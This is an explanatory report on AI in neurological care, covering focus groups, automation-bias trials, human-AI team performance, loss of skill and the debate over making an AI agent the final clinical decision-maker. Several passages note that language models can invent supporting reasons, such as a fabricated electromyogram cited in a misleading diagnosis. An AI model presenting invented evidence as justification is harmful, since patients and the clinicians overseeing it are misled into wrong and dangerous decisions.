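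*AI in Neurological Health Care* (Bedenik, Fennelly and Bennett, 2026) reports on two online focus groups held in Ireland in 2025, each about two hours long. Eleven of the 15 participants had a neurological condition, most commonly Parkinson's disease, epilepsy or multiple sclerosis, and the other four had a relative with one. Before the discussions, participants watched a short video on the benefits and risks of AI in healthcare. The researchers grouped the participants' comments into themes.

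The participants were hopeful about AI, provided that it was strictly regulated and supervised by people. They wanted faster diagnosis, and one parent had waited ten years for a son to be diagnosed. They also hoped that AI would connect symptoms that separate specialists had treated in isolation, but doubted that Ireland's fragmented records were ready for it. The same parent said that a wristband used to detect the son's seizures gave false alerts and no longer suited him when his type of seizure changed.

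Some participants wanted supervision by doctors but also more power for patients, who they thought should sometimes provide the oversight themselves. One described leaving decisions to the clinician as a "waste of time". Another, who had Parkinson's disease, had asked an AI system about involuntary movements, halved the dose of a drug as it suggested and checked with the neurologist, and the movements stopped. Others worried that patients might change their doses without telling anyone, particularly when the next appointment was six months away.

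Fifteen volunteers can't represent everyone with a neurological condition. Eleven had degrees, and several were active in patient advocacy. The researchers also didn't separate opinions about doctors' use of AI from opinions about patients' own use. All participants could give written consent and join a two-hour discussion, so only relatives could have represented people with advanced dementia or severe aphasia.

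## What human review adds and where it fails

The Irish focus groups wanted people to supervise AI. Supervision protects patients only if the supervisor notices and corrects the system's mistakes, and researchers have tested this by deliberately giving doctors wrong advice. Other studies compare the performance of a clinician working with AI to that of the clinician or the AI alone. The two kinds of study can give different results, because a doctor who misses most of a system's errors may still do better with it than without it if the system is usually right.

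### Doctors who follow wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when one's own judgement or the evidence should have led one to reject it. Ihsan Qazi and colleagues tested for it in a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025, later published in NEJM AI. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, an earlier version of the paper, describes 44 physicians who had all taken a 20-hour course on what language models can do and how to evaluate their answers critically. Each then had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could consult suggestions from OpenAI's GPT-4o alongside the usual reference works.

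Half the physicians could see the model's six suggestions unaltered. For the other half, the investigators had planted errors in three of them. The trial's protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, required subtle errors that a trained doctor should still be able to identify.

In one of the neurological cases, described by Bihorac (2026) in *When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis*, a 55-year-old woman had trouble swallowing, drooping eyelids and weakness that worsened during the day. Her blood contained antibodies associated with myasthenia gravis, a treatable disease in which the immune system disrupts signals from nerves to muscles. The altered suggestion was amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), which destroys the nerve cells that control movement and is usually fatal within a few years. It cited an electromyogram, a recording of electrical activity in the muscles,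 that was not in the information given to the physicians.

A doctor who accepted this suggestion could tell a woman with a treatable disease that she was dying, and leave her without drugs that might keep her breathing. The doctor would need some neurological knowledge to recognise that the symptoms don't fit ALS. Even without that knowledge, the doctor could notice that the electromyogram is missing, but only by going back to the case and looking for it.

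Physicians who could see the flawed suggestions averaged 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5%. These averages understate the effect of a wrong suggestion, because half of the first group's cases came with unaltered suggestions. If the two groups did equally well on those cases, the first group ranked the right diagnosis first in only about 62% of the cases with planted errors. Some of those correct answers may have come from physicians who never saw the error, since NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% of participants consulted the model.

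The trial had no group working without AI, so the gap combines the harm done by a bad suggestion with the benefit lost by not getting a good one. The trial also doesn't show whether the course helped, because all participants took it.

In an earlier American experiment, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues (2023) gave 457 clinicians in 13 states cases of acute respiratory failure, in which the lungs suddenly can't supply enough oxygen, and measured the clinicians' accuracy without AI. Bihorac reports that accuracy fell 11.3 percentage points below that level when the clinicians saw predictions from a systematically biased model. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* puts their accuracy with the biased model at 61.7%, which implies 73% without AI.

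### Explanations and experience

Jabbour and colleagues also tested the popular remedy of showing clinicians why the system reached its conclusion. Some participants saw which areas of the chest X-ray had influenced the prediction. Their accuracy with the biased model was 63.9%, and the difference of about two points from participants who saw no explanation could easily be chance.

A highlighted patch of lung shows where the evidence came from, but the clinician still has to judge whether it supports the diagnosis. Written explanations are less reliable still, because a language model produces its reasons the same way it produces its conclusions and can invent both. The non-existent electromyogram was part of such an explanation. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes another study in which explanations made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis, even though they contained errors.

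Explanations have added little even when the AI's predictions were useful. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reports a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain MRI scans. They were right 82.5% of the time without AI, 87.7% with its predictions and 88.5% when they also saw a map of the areas that influenced those predictions. Only the first increase was statistically significant, and practice may have contributed to it because the neurosurgeons completed the three conditions in sequence.

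Experience gives more protection, but not enough. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product, but which the researchers had written. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
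|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists got more than half of the misleading cases wrong. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites research showing that junior trainees and non-specialists agree with wrong outputs more often, and reports that people defer more when an output is harder to check. This is a particular problem for EEG reports in small hospitals without a specialist.

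In these experiments the systems were wrong far more often than a hospital would tolerate. With a real product, the reviewer might go days without seeing a mistake. AHRQ, the US agency for research on healthcare quality, warns that people monitor a system poorly when it is highly reliable, so reviewers could miss a larger share of its few errors. But doctors in a hospital can also examine the patient again, ask a colleague or notice that a treatment isn't working. The experiments allowed none of this, so their figures are a poor guide to how many errors a reviewer would catch on a ward.

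*How NYU Langone is combating 'automation bias'*, in Becker's Hospital Review, describes a pilot in which the New York health system used an AI tool to draft summaries of patients' hospital stays for 100 real general medicine admissions. Junior doctors edited a smaller share of these drafts than of drafts written by physicians, yet senior doctors who reviewed the notes found more inaccuracies in the AI's. Judged by edits alone, the AI's drafts would have seemed better. In a stroke patient's summary, such an inaccuracy could be a wrong date for restarting a blood thinner.

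### Clinician and AI compared with either alone

An early trial gave 50 American physicians an hour to diagnose up to six written cases, with or without a language model (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*). *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that the model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians who worked without it, but that access to the model did not significantly improve physicians' scores (the median was 76% with it and 74% without it).

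Later trials found larger benefits. *AI Consilium* reports that in a trial on treatment decisions, physicians with GPT-4 scored higher than those without it but took longer. Everett and colleagues customised a model to collaborate with doctors by comparing their opinion with its own and criticising both. Their preprint, *From Tool to Teammate*, reports that, compared with using conventional resources, physicians scored 9.9 points higher when the AI gave its opinion first and 6.8 points higher when it gave a second opinion. Physicians with AI did not clearly outperform the AI alone in either trial.

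*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from many fields, published between 2020 and mid-2023. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) summarises the results in standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores vary. People with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever of the two was better on its own. Adding AI improved people's performance by 0.46 when people were better than the AI, but adding people worsened the AI's performance by 0.54 when the AI was better.

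An invented example shows how a competent doctor can make a good system worse. Out of 100 cases, the doctor alone gets 20 wrong and the AI alone gets 10 wrong, including four that both get wrong. In 22 cases, only one of them is right, and in 16 of those it is the AI. If the doctor always chose correctly between the two answers, only the four shared errors would remain. If she chose at random, she would add about 11 errors, for a total of about 15, which is worse than the AI alone. To beat the AI, she has to choose correctly in at least 17 of the 22 disagreements.

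Clinical studies show much the same pattern. *Human-AI teaming in healthcare* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) analysed 52 of them and concluded that AI can improve clinicians' performance, but that the two together rarely achieve their full potential. Junior clinicians benefited more than senior ones. The physician's opinion piece in the Hindustan Times, apparently citing the same analysis, reports that clinicians with AI did seven percentage points better than clinicians alone, but that fewer than half of the teams did better than both the clinician alone and the AI alone.

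The evidence on language models is weaker. In *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call this evidence preliminary and highly uncertain, and ask for trials in real clinical work.

The experiments may also underestimate what people could achieve with practice. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analysed the 74 studies behind the earlier meta-analysis and argues that they were designed with too little attention to learning. A neurologist could learn which of the software's answers to distrust if she found out after each case whether she or the software was right, but in many areas of neurology she would never find out.

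Few neurological studies compare all three arrangements. The stroke study of plain CT scans described earlier did. Clinicians using the software made slightly fewer mistakes than the software alone, though the difference could be due to chance. The neurosurgeons' study did not test the AI alone.

Written cases probably also underestimate what a neurologist can contribute, because they give the doctor and the model the same facts, and models can reason very well from written facts. At the bedside, the neurologist can gather new ones. For example, she can ask a patient with drooping eyelids to look upwards for a minute and see whether the lids sink further. This simple test for myasthenia would be useful even to a doctor who reasons less well than the model. Review could therefore add more than these experiments suggest if the neurologist examines the patient, and less if she only reads the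 AI's text.

### What MIRA's simulated patients can't show

In a 2026 study in Nature, the autonomous agent MIRA diagnosed more cases correctly than physicians did. The cases came from real emergency department patients, but the consultations were simulated. According to Nature Asia, MIRA worked inside an isolated copy of a health record system, where it could choose from more than 85,000 options for ordering tests. It took each history by chatting with a second AI agent, which played the patient and answered from the documented history.

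The simulated patients answered from notes, so somebody had already questioned the real patients and decided what to write down. A simulated patient doesn't have aphasia, contradict her husband or forget which pills she takes. Old records contain only the results of tests and examinations that somebody carried out, and a note of "no weakness" doesn't show whether the doctor tested the patient's grip. The physicians in the comparison were also limited to the simulation, so they couldn't examine anyone.

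MIRA's actions did not affect any patient, so nobody got worse if it ordered a scan that a frail man could not tolerate or started a drug too late. Alfonso Valencia, a computational biologist quoted by the Science Media Centre, stressed that MIRA is not in use in real hospitals.

The result also has limited relevance to neurology. The cases covered eight diagnoses, and the ten physicians worked in internal medicine, radiology, and cancer and blood diseases. Above all, the study compared an agent with physicians and didn't test what happens when a physician reviews the agent's decisions, so a hospital can't use it to decide whether to remove the reviewer.

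### A trial with real patients in Kenya

AI Consult reads a clinician's notes during the consultation and comments without being asked. Michigan Public (2026) reports that Njeri, a clinical officer in Nairobi, credits it with helping her catch an infant's heart defect she would otherwise have missed. Clinical officers train for three years and provide much of Kenya's primary care, often with no senior colleague to consult.

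*AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025) found that clinicians who used an AI decision support tool at a chain of clinics made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) then tested whether patients at the same chain did better when clinicians had the tool. The trial randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics to work with or without the tool, which used GPT-4o. It enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025, and its main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, as judged by experts.

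Treatment failed in 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group. After the investigators adjusted for differences between clinicians and between clinics, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the plausible range was from 45% lower to 8% higher. They estimate that the tool's effect is between 13 fewer failures and one more per 1,000 patients. The tool may therefore have a modest benefit, but the trial rules out a large one.

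The clinicians' diagnoses seemed to improve with AI. Experts who reviewed 2,000 consultations were more likely to rate the diagnosis and treatment plan as appropriate when the clinician had used it. But they were judging the written record, so the tool may have improved the clinicians' notes as well as their thinking. A better diagnosis changes the outcome only if it leads to a different treatment, the patient takes it, and the illness would not have cleared up anyway. Most of the patients had infections or fevers, and about 98% in each group avoided treatment failure.

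Neurologists can draw only limited conclusions from this trial. About 13% of the patients had a neurological or psychiatric diagnosis. The investigators excluded anyone who needed emergency stabilisation or immediate referral, or who was too mentally impaired to consent, which ruled out people having a major stroke or in a coma. Two weeks is also too short to judge a change of epilepsy drug in someone who has a seizure every month. The clinicians were free to accept or ignore every suggestion, so the trial had no group treated by AI alone.

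### Doctors who reject correct advice

In the Kenyan trial, the tool issued a red alert when it classed something in the clinician's notes as wrong or harmful. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 of these alerts and rated the advice in 918 as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel considered the clinicians' response justified in only 284 cases.

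This is the opposite of automation bias, and it may help explain why better advice did not clearly improve outcomes. Some of the refusals may have been more reasonable than they looked, because the panel worked from records, and a clinician may have known that the patient couldn't afford a test or had already declined it. Even so, clinicians seem to have rejected a good deal of sound advice.

*First, do NOHARM* (2025) describes the same problem among physicians who answered requests for specialist advice. With an AI assistant, they improved modestly but still did worse than the best models alone. In the chat transcripts, the assistant had made many appropriate recommendations that the physicians left out. If they had included all of its recommendations, their answers would have scored higher than both their actual answers and the AI's, so the physicians were contributing something the AI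 had missed.

The two kinds of error can occur together. In *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026), physicians judged the outputs of several models, and with one model they trusted 67 incorrect outputs and distrusted 37 correct ones. Telling these physicians to be more sceptical would probably have reduced the first number and increased the second. The review rule given earlier counts both kinds of error. A hospital that measured only how often its doctors overrule the software could not tell which kind they were making.

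### Loss of skill

A reviewer has to be able to do the task well enough to recognise a bad result, and she may lose that ability if software usually does the task for her. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) found that after endoscopists started using AI that marks suspicious growths on the screen, they detected growths less often when working without it than they had before. The study was observational, so a change in the patients or in the doctors' workload could have contributed. Agweyu and colleagues cite the study as a reason for caution about their own tool.

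Students may never acquire the skill. Bihorac describes a 2026 preprint in which researchers in China randomly assigned fourth-year medical students to one of several AI tools or to none. A week after the researchers withdrew the tools, each student had to diagnose one difficult case. Of those whose AI had only asked them to explain their reasoning, 24.6% got it right, compared with 14.4% of those who had been able to ask the AI for answers and 9% of those who had worked without AI.

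Students who could get answers from the AI did no worse than students who worked alone. But this was a single case, the analysis covered only 389 of the 496 students, and one week is too short to show much about effects over a career. The result suggests that the effect on learning depends on what the software requires the person to do. An AI that asked trainee neurologists where they thought the damage was, before showing its own answer, might teach them more than one that produced a finished report.

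In neurology, this loss is most likely to occur in the EEG laboratory. A normal EEG contains many waves that resemble epileptic spikes, and neurologists learn to tell them apart by reading many recordings. A trainee who has only corrected AI drafts might miss the mistakes that the hospital employs her to catch. She would also have to read the EEGs herself if the software failed. The colonoscopy result makes this loss plausible, but it doesn't show how quickly the skill would fade or how much practice would preserve it.

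### When review is effective

The reviewer needs information that didn't come from the AI. A neurologist who receives only the summary "progressive weakness, electromyogram consistent with ALS" has no reason to doubt it, but she has several if she also sees the blood result, the original notes and the patient. The studies of explanations support this indirectly, since more output from the same system did not reliably help clinicians reject its mistakes. In acute stroke, the radiologist has to see the original scan as well as the image on which the AI has marked the suspected clot.

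Many doctors, including W. Michael Brode in a 2026 review that Bihorac cites, recommend forming an opinion before looking at the AI's. The evidence that this improves accuracy is poor. In the published version of Everett's trial, 70 physicians averaged 85% when the AI went first and 82% when they went first, but the difference was not significant. In another experiment, 48 physicians listened to heart sounds while the AI's advice became steadily less reliable, and recording their own judgement first did not make them more accurate overall. Liu, Zhang and colleagues found larger benefits when clinicians saw the case and the AI's output together than when they judged first.

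A better argument for the doctor going first is that it helps her judge how much the AI's agreement means. Everett and colleagues examined 58 exchanges between physicians and the AI. When the AI had received the physician's list of three possible diagnoses, its answer included all three in 48% of cases. When the AI answered first, the two lists shared all three diagnoses in only 3%. If a doctor tells the system what she suspects and it agrees, it may only be repeating her opinion. For an independent check, she should write down her view and keep it from the AI until it has answered. In stroke this need not take any extra time, because the radiologist can read the scan while the software analyses it.

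Reviewers also need at least enough time to open the original record and, when the decision depends on it, to examine the patient. Extra time doesn't guarantee a good review, however. Physicians in Qazi's trial averaged twelve and a half minutes per case, more than many clinics allow, and the planted errors still misled them. In an editorial on Jabbour's study, Rohan Khera and colleagues expected ordinary time pressure to make automation bias worse. That is reasonable, but these trials did not compare hurried reviewers with unhurried ones.

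The number of cases also has to be manageable, though the argument for this rests more on psychological research on vigilance than on clinical trials. If a neurologist signs ten AI-drafted EEG reports a day and 2% of them are wrong, she will see about one error a week. If she catches half of these errors, she will find one a fortnight among a hundred reports, and she will have learned from the 98 correct ones that checking is a waste of time. She would be more likely to stay attentive if she reviewed fewer reports and a larger share of them were doubtful.

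## Whether an AI agent should be the final decision-maker

If a neurologist signs a hundred EEG reports drafted by software and catches only half of the errors, the hospital might ask why it needs her signature. It could let the software make the final decision and give her more time with patients.

The final decision-maker is the party whose choice takes effect unless someone intervenes, and whom others expect to justify that choice. Software can meet the first condition, as a brain stimulator does hundreds of times a day when it delivers a burst of current. But nobody expects the stimulator to justify a burst, and a patient who is unhappy with one goes to the neurologist who programmed the device. The stimulator has clinical authority over each burst, while the neurologist remains the final decision-maker about the treatment. Making an AI agent the final decision-maker would mean also giving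 it the neurologist's role of deciding on the treatment and justifying it.

### The argument from justification

The main argument against doing so has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A final clinical decision imposes a risk on a particular person.
2. Whoever imposes that risk must be able to justify it to that person and bear the consequences if the decision was wrong.
3. An AI agent can do neither.
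4. Therefore, an AI agent should not make final clinical decisions.

One objection to the first premise is that a patient who consents takes the risk herself. This is largely true of a competent patient with time to think, but even she chooses among options that someone else selected and described. A stroke patient may not be able to consent, and withholding treatment also puts her at risk. The premise is weakest for small administrative decisions, such as the date of a routine follow-up, because they involve hardly any risk.

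The second premise requires more than accuracy. If a patient bleeds into the brain after thrombolysis, the family will want to know why the doctor thought the drug was worth the risk. If the doctor's explanation is poor, the family can demand an apology and an investigation, and the doctor may lose her licence.

Doctors often fall short of this standard too. The Star's *AI is making doctors answer a question* (2026) describes how the neurologist Lee Schwamm has learned to read subtle signs and combine information that is hard to put into words. A doctor with this skill can't fully explain how she reached a diagnosis. To justify a decision, she has to give reasons that support it, answer questions about them and admit when one fails, but she doesn't have to describe how her brain produced it. The family can then compare her answers with the scan and the notes.

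Language models can already give reasons at any hour, often in plainer words than a doctor would use. But some of those reasons are false, as with the invented electromyogram in the Pakistani trial. Better models may invent fewer facts, so this half of the third premise could stop being true.

The other half, about bearing consequences, is less likely to change. A hospital can switch off a faulty agent, and its developer can retrain it. These steps protect future patients, but as far as anyone knows, the agent itself has nothing to lose. Schwamm sees a related limit in conversations about serious illness. He thinks a doctor should look a patient in the eye when telling her she has ten years or six months to live.

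Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion doesn't quite follow, because a company or hospital could answer for the agent. Nobody at a hospital decides each result of its blood analyser, but if the machine reports a wrong clotting value and a patient bleeds, the hospital can still investigate, apologise, pay compensation and replace the machine. The argument therefore shows that somebody must answer for an agent's decisions, but not that a human must make them all.

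### The responsibility gap

Philosophers have argued for two decades about whether anyone can fairly be held responsible for a machine's decision. Andreas Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), started from the principle that responsibility requires control, which means a person must know the relevant facts, be free to decide and have alternatives.

The operator of an ordinary machine can control it because she knows from the manual how it will behave. If the machine behaves as described, she is responsible for the result, and if it doesn't, the manufacturer is. But a machine that learns during use changes its own rules, so neither the operator nor the manufacturer can predict what it will do. Matthias concluded that nobody has enough control over such a machine to be justly held responsible for some of its actions. Society must either give up these machines, which he thought unrealistic,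 or accept this gap in responsibility.

One of Matthias's examples was a system that looks for lung cancer cells in biopsy images, intended for places without a senior pathologist. Its developers had made missed cancers very unlikely by accepting more false alarms. Matthias thought the programmer couldn't justly be blamed for a false alarm if the system's limits were known beforehand. He also rejected the remedy of having an expert check each diagnosis, because a clinic with an expert wouldn't need the system.

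The argument fits some neurological software better than others. Some stroke classifiers always give the same output for the same scan, and their rules don't change between updates. A hospital can measure such a classifier's error rate and decide whether to accept it, much as it accepts a drug with known side effects, even though it can't predict which patients will be harmed. An agent built on a language model is closer to the machine Matthias had in mind, because its behaviour depends on the messages and records it reads, even if the model never changes.

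Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) reply in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* that Matthias described only one of several problems. The neurological examples in this table are invented.

| Gap | What is missing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Anyone whom others can fairly blame | An agent stops a blood thinner after misreading a letter, and nobody could have foreseen it |
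| Moral accountability | People who can explain their reasons to each other | A neurologist can't tell a patient why the software called her EEG abnormal |
| Public accountability | Public bodies that can explain their decisions to citizens | A health service can't say why a company's triage software puts certain patients last |
| Active responsibility | People who are aware of their duty to prevent harm, and able and motivated to fulfil it | Engineers concentrate on speed and assume that the hospital will take care of safety |

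They also point out that culpability gaps existed before learning machines. In a large organisation, so many people contribute to a decision that it may be impossible to blame any one of them, which philosophers call the problem of many hands. This weakens the suggestion that a company or hospital could simply answer for its agent. Either could compensate a family and still be unable to name anyone who had thought about their mother's case.

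Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think Matthias was too fatalistic, but also doubt that a new liability law or more explainable software would be enough. They recommend "meaningful human control", which means designing the whole system of people and machines to respond to the relevant human reasons and to suit the abilities of the people involved. This requires the people who answer for an agent to understand it well enough to change what it does, but it doesn't require a doctor to approve every action. Matthias later put more emphasis on corporate power, telling The Irish Times (2023) that closing the gap means tackling companies such as Google and Apple.

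Naming a doctor as the responsible person can give her a reason to follow AI advice that she believes is wrong. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon et al., 2026) argues that this arrangement moves responsibility for AI safety from developers to doctors. It gives the example of an endocrinologist who sees a harmless cyst on a thyroid scan, but the software has flagged the cyst as highly suspicious. If she accepts the output, the patient may have an unnecessary biopsy. If she overrules it, she has to reassure the patient and document why she didn't order one.

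### Clinicians who expect to answer for the agent

*Healthcare Professionals' Perspectives on Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Work* (Mache, Klimaschewski and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 11 doctors and 14 nurses in Germany. The interviewees were fairly comfortable with agents that book appointments, write documentation or coordinate referrals, but more worried about agents that act on uncertain or risky clinical questions. They expected to remain responsible in either case. One doctor said, "I can't really say, 'The AI did it, not me.'" A nurse pointed out that patients would take their complaints to the staff, even if the staff hadn't made the decision.

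Some of them also feared losing control over their work, and Matthias considered it unjust to hold people responsible for what they cannot control. Another nurse expected that staff would find it hard to stop thinking about work after a shift, because the agent would still be running and might need someone to intervene. These were mostly predictions about systems the interviewees had not used, and the researchers had described agentic AI to them at the start. The interviews show what clinicians expect, but not how hospitals would divide the blame.

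Clinicians may also want to make the final decision for their own reasons. Zhang, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Receptiveness of physicians towards artificial intelligence-driven drug prescription*, surveyed 2,708 doctors in China. Although 78% expected to be ready within five years for AI that prescribes drugs, 66% valued their own autonomy above the AI's clinical efficacy when they had to choose. The researchers interpret this as a preference for AI that prescribes only at a doctor's discretion. But a patient has little reason to value her doctor's autonomy for its own sake if it leads to worse treatment.

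In *Investigating the Potential Effects of Medical AI Systems on Physician Autonomy*, a small test of an interview guide, all participants agreed that AI should not replace doctors as clinical decision-makers. Some reasoned that doctors should stay in charge because they are legally accountable. That accountability is a good reason for a doctor to be careful under today's law, but it can't show whether the law should stay the same.

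### Judging what this patient values

Another argument against letting an AI agent make the final decision is that the decision depends on the patient's values, which no forecast can supply. For example, a hypothetical violinist with epilepsy might have to choose between a drug that will probably stop her seizures but may make her hands shake, and a gentler one that may leave her with one or two seizures a year, enough to keep her from driving.

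Software might find out what a patient wants better than a hurried doctor could. Her neurologist may have fifteen minutes, and she may be too embarrassed to mention that she is trying to get pregnant. A language model could ask about her life over several evenings, in her first language. Some evidence suggests that software can ask good questions. *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (Medical Economics, 2026) reports that, across 159 simulated consultations, physicians rated Google's AMIE system favourably for drawing out patients' complaints in 97% of assessments, against 50% for doctors. But simulated patients don't have to live with the treatment, so these consultations are a weak test of whether software can discover what a real patient values.

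If the software does turn out to be better at eliciting preferences, the violinist would understand what each drug could mean for her and could make the choice herself. Such software would therefore strengthen the patient's claim to decide, and would not justify letting the software or the doctor decide for her.

For patients who can't speak for themselves, a person with recognised standing still has to decide, however well software predicts their wishes. The software also contains value judgements that a patient may never hear about. The developers of Matthias's cancer detector decided that a false alarm was better than a missed cancer. If an EEG product were designed with the same priority, more healthy people would be diagnosed with epilepsy and lose their driving licences, including some who would rather have accepted a higher risk of a missed diagnosis.

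### Unfamiliar errors, repeated many times

The other argument is that an agent's mistakes may be harder to anticipate than a doctor's. Neurologists know many of the mistakes that tired or inexperienced doctors make, such as dismissing a stroke as an inner-ear problem because the patient's main complaint is dizziness, and they can teach trainees to look out for them. An agent may fail over something that would never trouble a doctor, such as an unusual date format in a transferred record, and nobody would think to check for it. If many hospitals use the same agent, it could repeat the mistake in all of them.

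Human errors are also common, and doctors often can't explain them. A whole generation of doctors may also learn the same mistaken rule. A developer who finds a fault in an agent can correct it everywhere with one update, whereas retraining thousands of neurologists takes years. Whether an agent is more dangerous because it repeats its errors therefore depends largely on how quickly someone notices them.

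An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose neurologists make 100,000 decisions a year and get 2% wrong, or 2,000, while an agent would get 1% wrong, or 1,000. Now suppose an update makes the agent get half its decisions wrong for the 10% of patients scanned on one make of machine. About 833 patients a month have such a scan, so the fault adds about 408 errors a month. If the hospitals find it within a month, the agent makes about 1,400 errors that year, still fewer than the neurologists. The agent loses its advantage after about two and a half months, and if nobody notices the fault all year, it makes 5,900 errors.

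The hospitals would probably find such a fault quickly in a system that detects blocked arteries. It might take them years in one that predicts whether comatose patients will recover, because once treatment is withdrawn after a poor prognosis, no one can learn whether the patient would have recovered.

### The case for AI alone

In August 2026, the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors argued in the medical journal JAMA that doctors' supervision of AI may soon make care worse. Their essay, *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, argues that AI already rivals or outperforms doctors at five cognitive tasks: gathering information from patients, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing treatment that follows guidelines, and managing chronic diseases. It adds that AI is improving, while doctors risk losing skills by relying on it. The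 essay also draws on the meta-analysis of 106 experiments described earlier, in which people tended to make results worse when the AI was better than they were. It concludes that AI alone is likely to give better care than doctors, with or without AI.

Medical Economics reports that OpenAI's o3 model ranked the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, while 20 internal medicine physicians tested on a subset of those cases did so in 15.9%. On 56 other difficult cases, a Microsoft system reached the right diagnosis about four times as often as physicians and spent less on tests. But those physicians had to work without the colleagues, textbooks and internet access that doctors normally have.

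Two other studies are closer to ordinary care. Physicians Practice's *AI alone may outperform your care team by 2030* (2026) describes a Cedars-Sinai system that made optimal treatment recommendations in 77.1% of 461 real cases, compared with 67.1% for physicians. In a 2023 randomised trial, people with type 2 diabetes reached their best insulin dose in a median of 15 days when a voice-based AI adjusted it, compared with more than 56 days under standard care. This result is the most relevant to delegation because the AI changed real patients' treatment, but epilepsy has no measurement as dependable as blood glucose.

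Most of the other evidence comes from written or simulated cases, as the essay acknowledges. epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026) notes that real consultations add a known point of failure, the exchange of information between the person and the model. The essay also makes an exception for radiology, where AI alone has not reliably beaten doctors. That exception covers much of neurology, which depends heavily on scans.

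Evidence also conflicts on whether doctors make good AI worse. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, doctors who used AI did not perform significantly differently from the AI alone. The odds ratio was 1.24 in the doctors' favour, with a plausible range of 0.45 to 3.44, so the doctors could have been considerably better or worse than the AI.

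*Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD, on "Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians"* raises a more basic objection, which is that research on the quality of care has repeatedly found that doing better on measurable steps doesn't necessarily make patients healthier. Ranji's example is the Kenyan trial, where the records improved but treatment failures did not clearly fall.

Two of the four authors have commercial interests in the outcome. Neal Khosla is chief executive of Curai Health, an AI clinic company, and Vinod Khosla has invested in Curai and in OpenAI. The oncologist Vinay Prasad replies that most JAMA essays come from people who profit from what they recommend. If so, those essays also warrant caution. Vinod Khosla's position is more complicated than his investments suggest. *Medicine Needs to Get Serious About AI*, an essay he later co-wrote, discloses his stake in a company where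 doctors supervise AI assistants. It calls for experiments with putting AI in control, which is easier to defend than predicting that AI alone will be best.

### The reply from doctors

John Whyte, the American Medical Association's chief executive, rejected the idea in Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*. He doubted that anyone with chest pain would want a language model to treat them in an emergency department, and denied that performing a diagnostic test amounts to practising medicine. The first objection is based only on what patients want now, which might change if the language model saved more lives. The second is stronger, because the essay's five tasks don't include deciding which risks a patient should take.

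AMA's *The Physician's Role in the Digital and AI Era of Medicine* (2026), which appeared the same week, gives the association's position in full. It lists five enduring responsibilities of physicians:

- preserving trust through human connection
- demonstrating and promoting clinical judgement
- leading the evolution of medical practice
- stewarding the responsible use of technology
- advancing the profession, which includes training future physicians

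The AMA says clinical judgement includes balancing competing risks and making decisions that fit the patient's circumstances and goals. It also says technology alone can't provide the accountability patients rely on, but gives no argument for this. As a doctors' organisation, it has an interest in the answer too. The document is more flexible than Whyte's remarks, however. In it, the AMA doesn't try to preserve every task physicians perform today, and accepts that technology can safely support some of their responsibilities.

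Writing in *Annals of Internal Medicine* in October, Andrew Parsons and Adam Rodman accept that AI can match or exceed doctors at some diagnostic tasks, according to UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026). But they argue that choosing a treatment has no single correct answer, because real patients often have other illnesses, difficult circumstances or goals that the trials didn't measure. A good doctor therefore often departs from the technically correct answer, and someone has to be accountable for that decision.

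This exposes a weakness in one of the JAMA essay's five tasks. If researchers score prescriptions by whether they follow guidelines, they will count a justified exception as a mistake. Suppose a frail man with Parkinson's disease would rather be stiff than risk the hallucinations that a higher dose gave him last year. His neurologist may be right to leave him undertreated by the guideline's standard, but an AI that raised the dose could score higher.

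Parsons and Rodman also claim that a doctor who must answer for a decision weighs it differently from "a system with nothing to lose". This is plausible, but the difference isn't always good for the patient. Fear of blame can lead a doctor to order a needless scan or, as in the thyroid example, follow advice she doesn't believe. They add that the doctor's ownership is real only if she still thinks the decision through. By that standard, a neurologist who signs AI reports without reading them provides no meaningful accountability. Parsons reported no financial interest, and Rodman has done unrelated work for Google.

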